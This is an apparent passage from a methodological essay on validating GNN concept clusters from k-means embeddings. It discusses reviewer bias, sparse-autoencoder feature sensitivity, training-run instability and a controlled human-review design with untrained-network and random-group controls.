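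One reason to show the nearest examples is that k-means assigns every node to a cluster, even if the fit is poor, so a random sample can make a useful concept look messier than it is. A reasonable compromise would be to use the nearest examples to suggest a name and random ones to check whether it is right.

The reviewer could also be wrong in the opposite direction, if patterns just like the examples fall outside the cluster. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied this problem in language models rather than graph neural networks, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of clusters. If every text that activates a feature mentions a watermelon, the feature might seem to stand for "watermelon". The study measured how reliably such a feature activates on new texts about watermelons.

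1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the feature, including the ten that activate it most.
2. Have another language model write ten new texts like them, without giving it a description of the feature.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and calculate the share that activates the feature. This share is the feature's sensitivity.

Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the texts that should have activated them. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

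The new texts might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people rate them without knowing where they came from. The raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. They were also paying attention, since they rated every text written for an unrelated feature as "weakly related" or "unrelated".

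A failure rate of 6% is fairly low, and most features with a clear meaning were also sensitive. But Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of their original 10,000 features, dropping rare ones and those that no longer responded to shortened examples. They say this may have favoured simpler features. It isn't clear how well the figure applies to GNN clusters. The experiment would be easy to repeat on BA-Shapes, by attaching houses to new base graphs and counting how many of their roofs land in the "roof" cluster.

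### Patterns that nobody recognises

Reviewers are more likely to approve patterns they already know. Whether this matters depends on how much more often the network uses familiar patterns than unfamiliar ones. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

odds(used, given approval) = odds(used) × P(approved | used) / P(approved | not used)

Suppose a network has 30 concepts, its predictions depend on 12 of them, and a reviewer approves the concepts they recognise. If the reviewer recognises half of the 12 used concepts and half of the other 18, they approve 15 concepts, of which six are used. That is 40%, the same share as among all 30. If the reviewer instead recognises nine of the used concepts and six of the others, nine of the 15 approved concepts are used, or 60%.

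The second case is probably more realistic for chemistry. Chemists know the nitro group partly because it causes mutations, and for the same reason it can help a network predict accurately. Less is known about the shapes of Reddit threads, so a reviewer's recognition of a concept should count for less there.

Even in the second case, the reviewer discards three concepts that the network uses, and these may well be the most valuable to know about.

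GCExplainer does this kind of filtering when it removes the base-graph clusters in BA-Shapes. If the network recognises a house node partly by its small number of neighbours, those clusters show the nodes with more neighbours that it is distinguished from. The basis for the default answer in BA-2Motifs is even easier to miss. The network predicts "ring" because there is no house, and the clusters that remain in that case contain mostly background.

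The same preference can affect how researchers judge a method. Magister and Liò hypothesise that theirs will extract concepts "aligned with human expectations".

Many strange clusters will be accidents of the clustering or of the choice of k, so not all of them should be kept. But a cluster should be discarded only after checking that it makes no difference to the predictions, for instance by replacing its members' embeddings. If an unfamiliar cluster does affect the predictions, a chemist should examine it again, even if it has no name.

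### Another training run

Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and data can end up with different concepts. Rerunning k-means on one network doesn't reveal this, because the embeddings stay the same.

The red and blue nodes are an extreme case. When blue is in the majority, one network could highlight the violet node and another the green node, and both networks would be perfectly accurate. A reviewer who had seen only one of them might think violet was evidence for one class, and a reviewer of the other would think the opposite.

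Real training runs also provide some evidence. Azzolin and colleagues trained SMGNN normally on the digits and measured how well its highlighting matched the digit by AUC, where 50 is chance. The average was 43.2, with a standard deviation of 18.5 between runs. Accuracy varied by 8.0 points. For local explanations, Cvetković and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's results depend heavily on the model, its configuration and the random seed. Neither result is about clusters of embeddings, which could be more or less stable.

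Whether reviewing one trained network is enough depends on what the review is meant to support. It is enough for a laboratory that plans to use that network and never retrain it. If the laboratory retrains the network every month on new molecules, last month's approval may not apply. A general claim such as "GNNs learn nitro groups from these data" needs evidence from more than one training run.

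The obvious check is to train several networks and match their clusters by overlap, the number of nodes in both clusters divided by the number in either. Suppose one network has a cluster of 80 nodes named "roof", and the closest cluster in another has 100 nodes, 70 of them shared. The overlap is 70 / 110 ≈ 0.64. The reviewer could then look at the 40 nodes that are in only one of the clusters to judge whether "roof" is still a good name.

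### A review that could fail

A review is unlikely to go badly if every cluster comes from the network under study and the reviewer knows what the network is supposed to have learned. Tian and colleagues used a better design. A fifth of their samples were real examples, a fifth were deliberately unrelated, and the raters didn't know which were which.

For GNN concepts, a reviewer might see 40 clusters in random order. Twenty come from the trained network, ten come from the same network before training, with random weights and the same k, and ten are randomly chosen groups of nodes, matched in size to real clusters.

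| Source | Clusters | Approved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Untrained network | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Random groups | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The random groups show that this reviewer doesn't find meaning in just anything. But the untrained network did almost as well as the trained one, so the approvals are hardly evidence that training produced the concepts. This outcome is quite likely on BA-Shapes, where adding up neighbours can separate all the positions in a house. The trained network may still use these groups, since it may rely on distinctions that were there before training, but the reviewer's approval can't show whether it does.

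The reviewer should see random members of each cluster, without the completeness and purity scores, the class labels or the expected motif. Someone who has already tuned k and n until a motif appeared would be a poor choice of reviewer, because they know what to look for.

Several people should review the same clusters independently. Raw agreement between them can be misleading, so the organiser should correct it for chance with Cohen's kappa:

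κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who each approve 80% of clusters would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 70%, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06, barely better than chance. The reviewers should also name each cluster themselves, because two people can approve the same cluster for different reasons.

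Finally, reviewers should predict the network's output on new graphs for which the approved names and a likely shortcut lead to different answers. For BA-2Motifs, the organiser could use a base graph with nothing attached. A reviewer who believes the network detects both houses and rings has no reason to expect either answer, but a network with a default answer will probably give that answer every time. Replacing two triangles with a six-node ring would also test the name "triangle".

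| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Random groups of nodes | The reviewer finds meaning in anything |
| Clusters from an untrained network | The pattern comes from the data or from message passing, not from training |
| Hidden scores, class labels and expected motif | The reviewer sees what the designers hoped for |
| Random members | The nearest examples hide a mixed cluster |
| Several reviewers, with agreement measured | The name reflects one person's judgement |
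| Predictions on new graphs | The concept is plausible but the network follows another rule |
| Clusters from a second training run | The concept belongs to one run only |

If two patterns occur together in every test graph, separating them still takes an intervention.

A review like this also takes time. With five drawings for each of 40 clusters, three reviewers would make 600 judgements before predicting anything. To reduce the work, researchers could first test which clusters affect the network's predictions, then ask reviewers to interpret only those, including any that look like noise.
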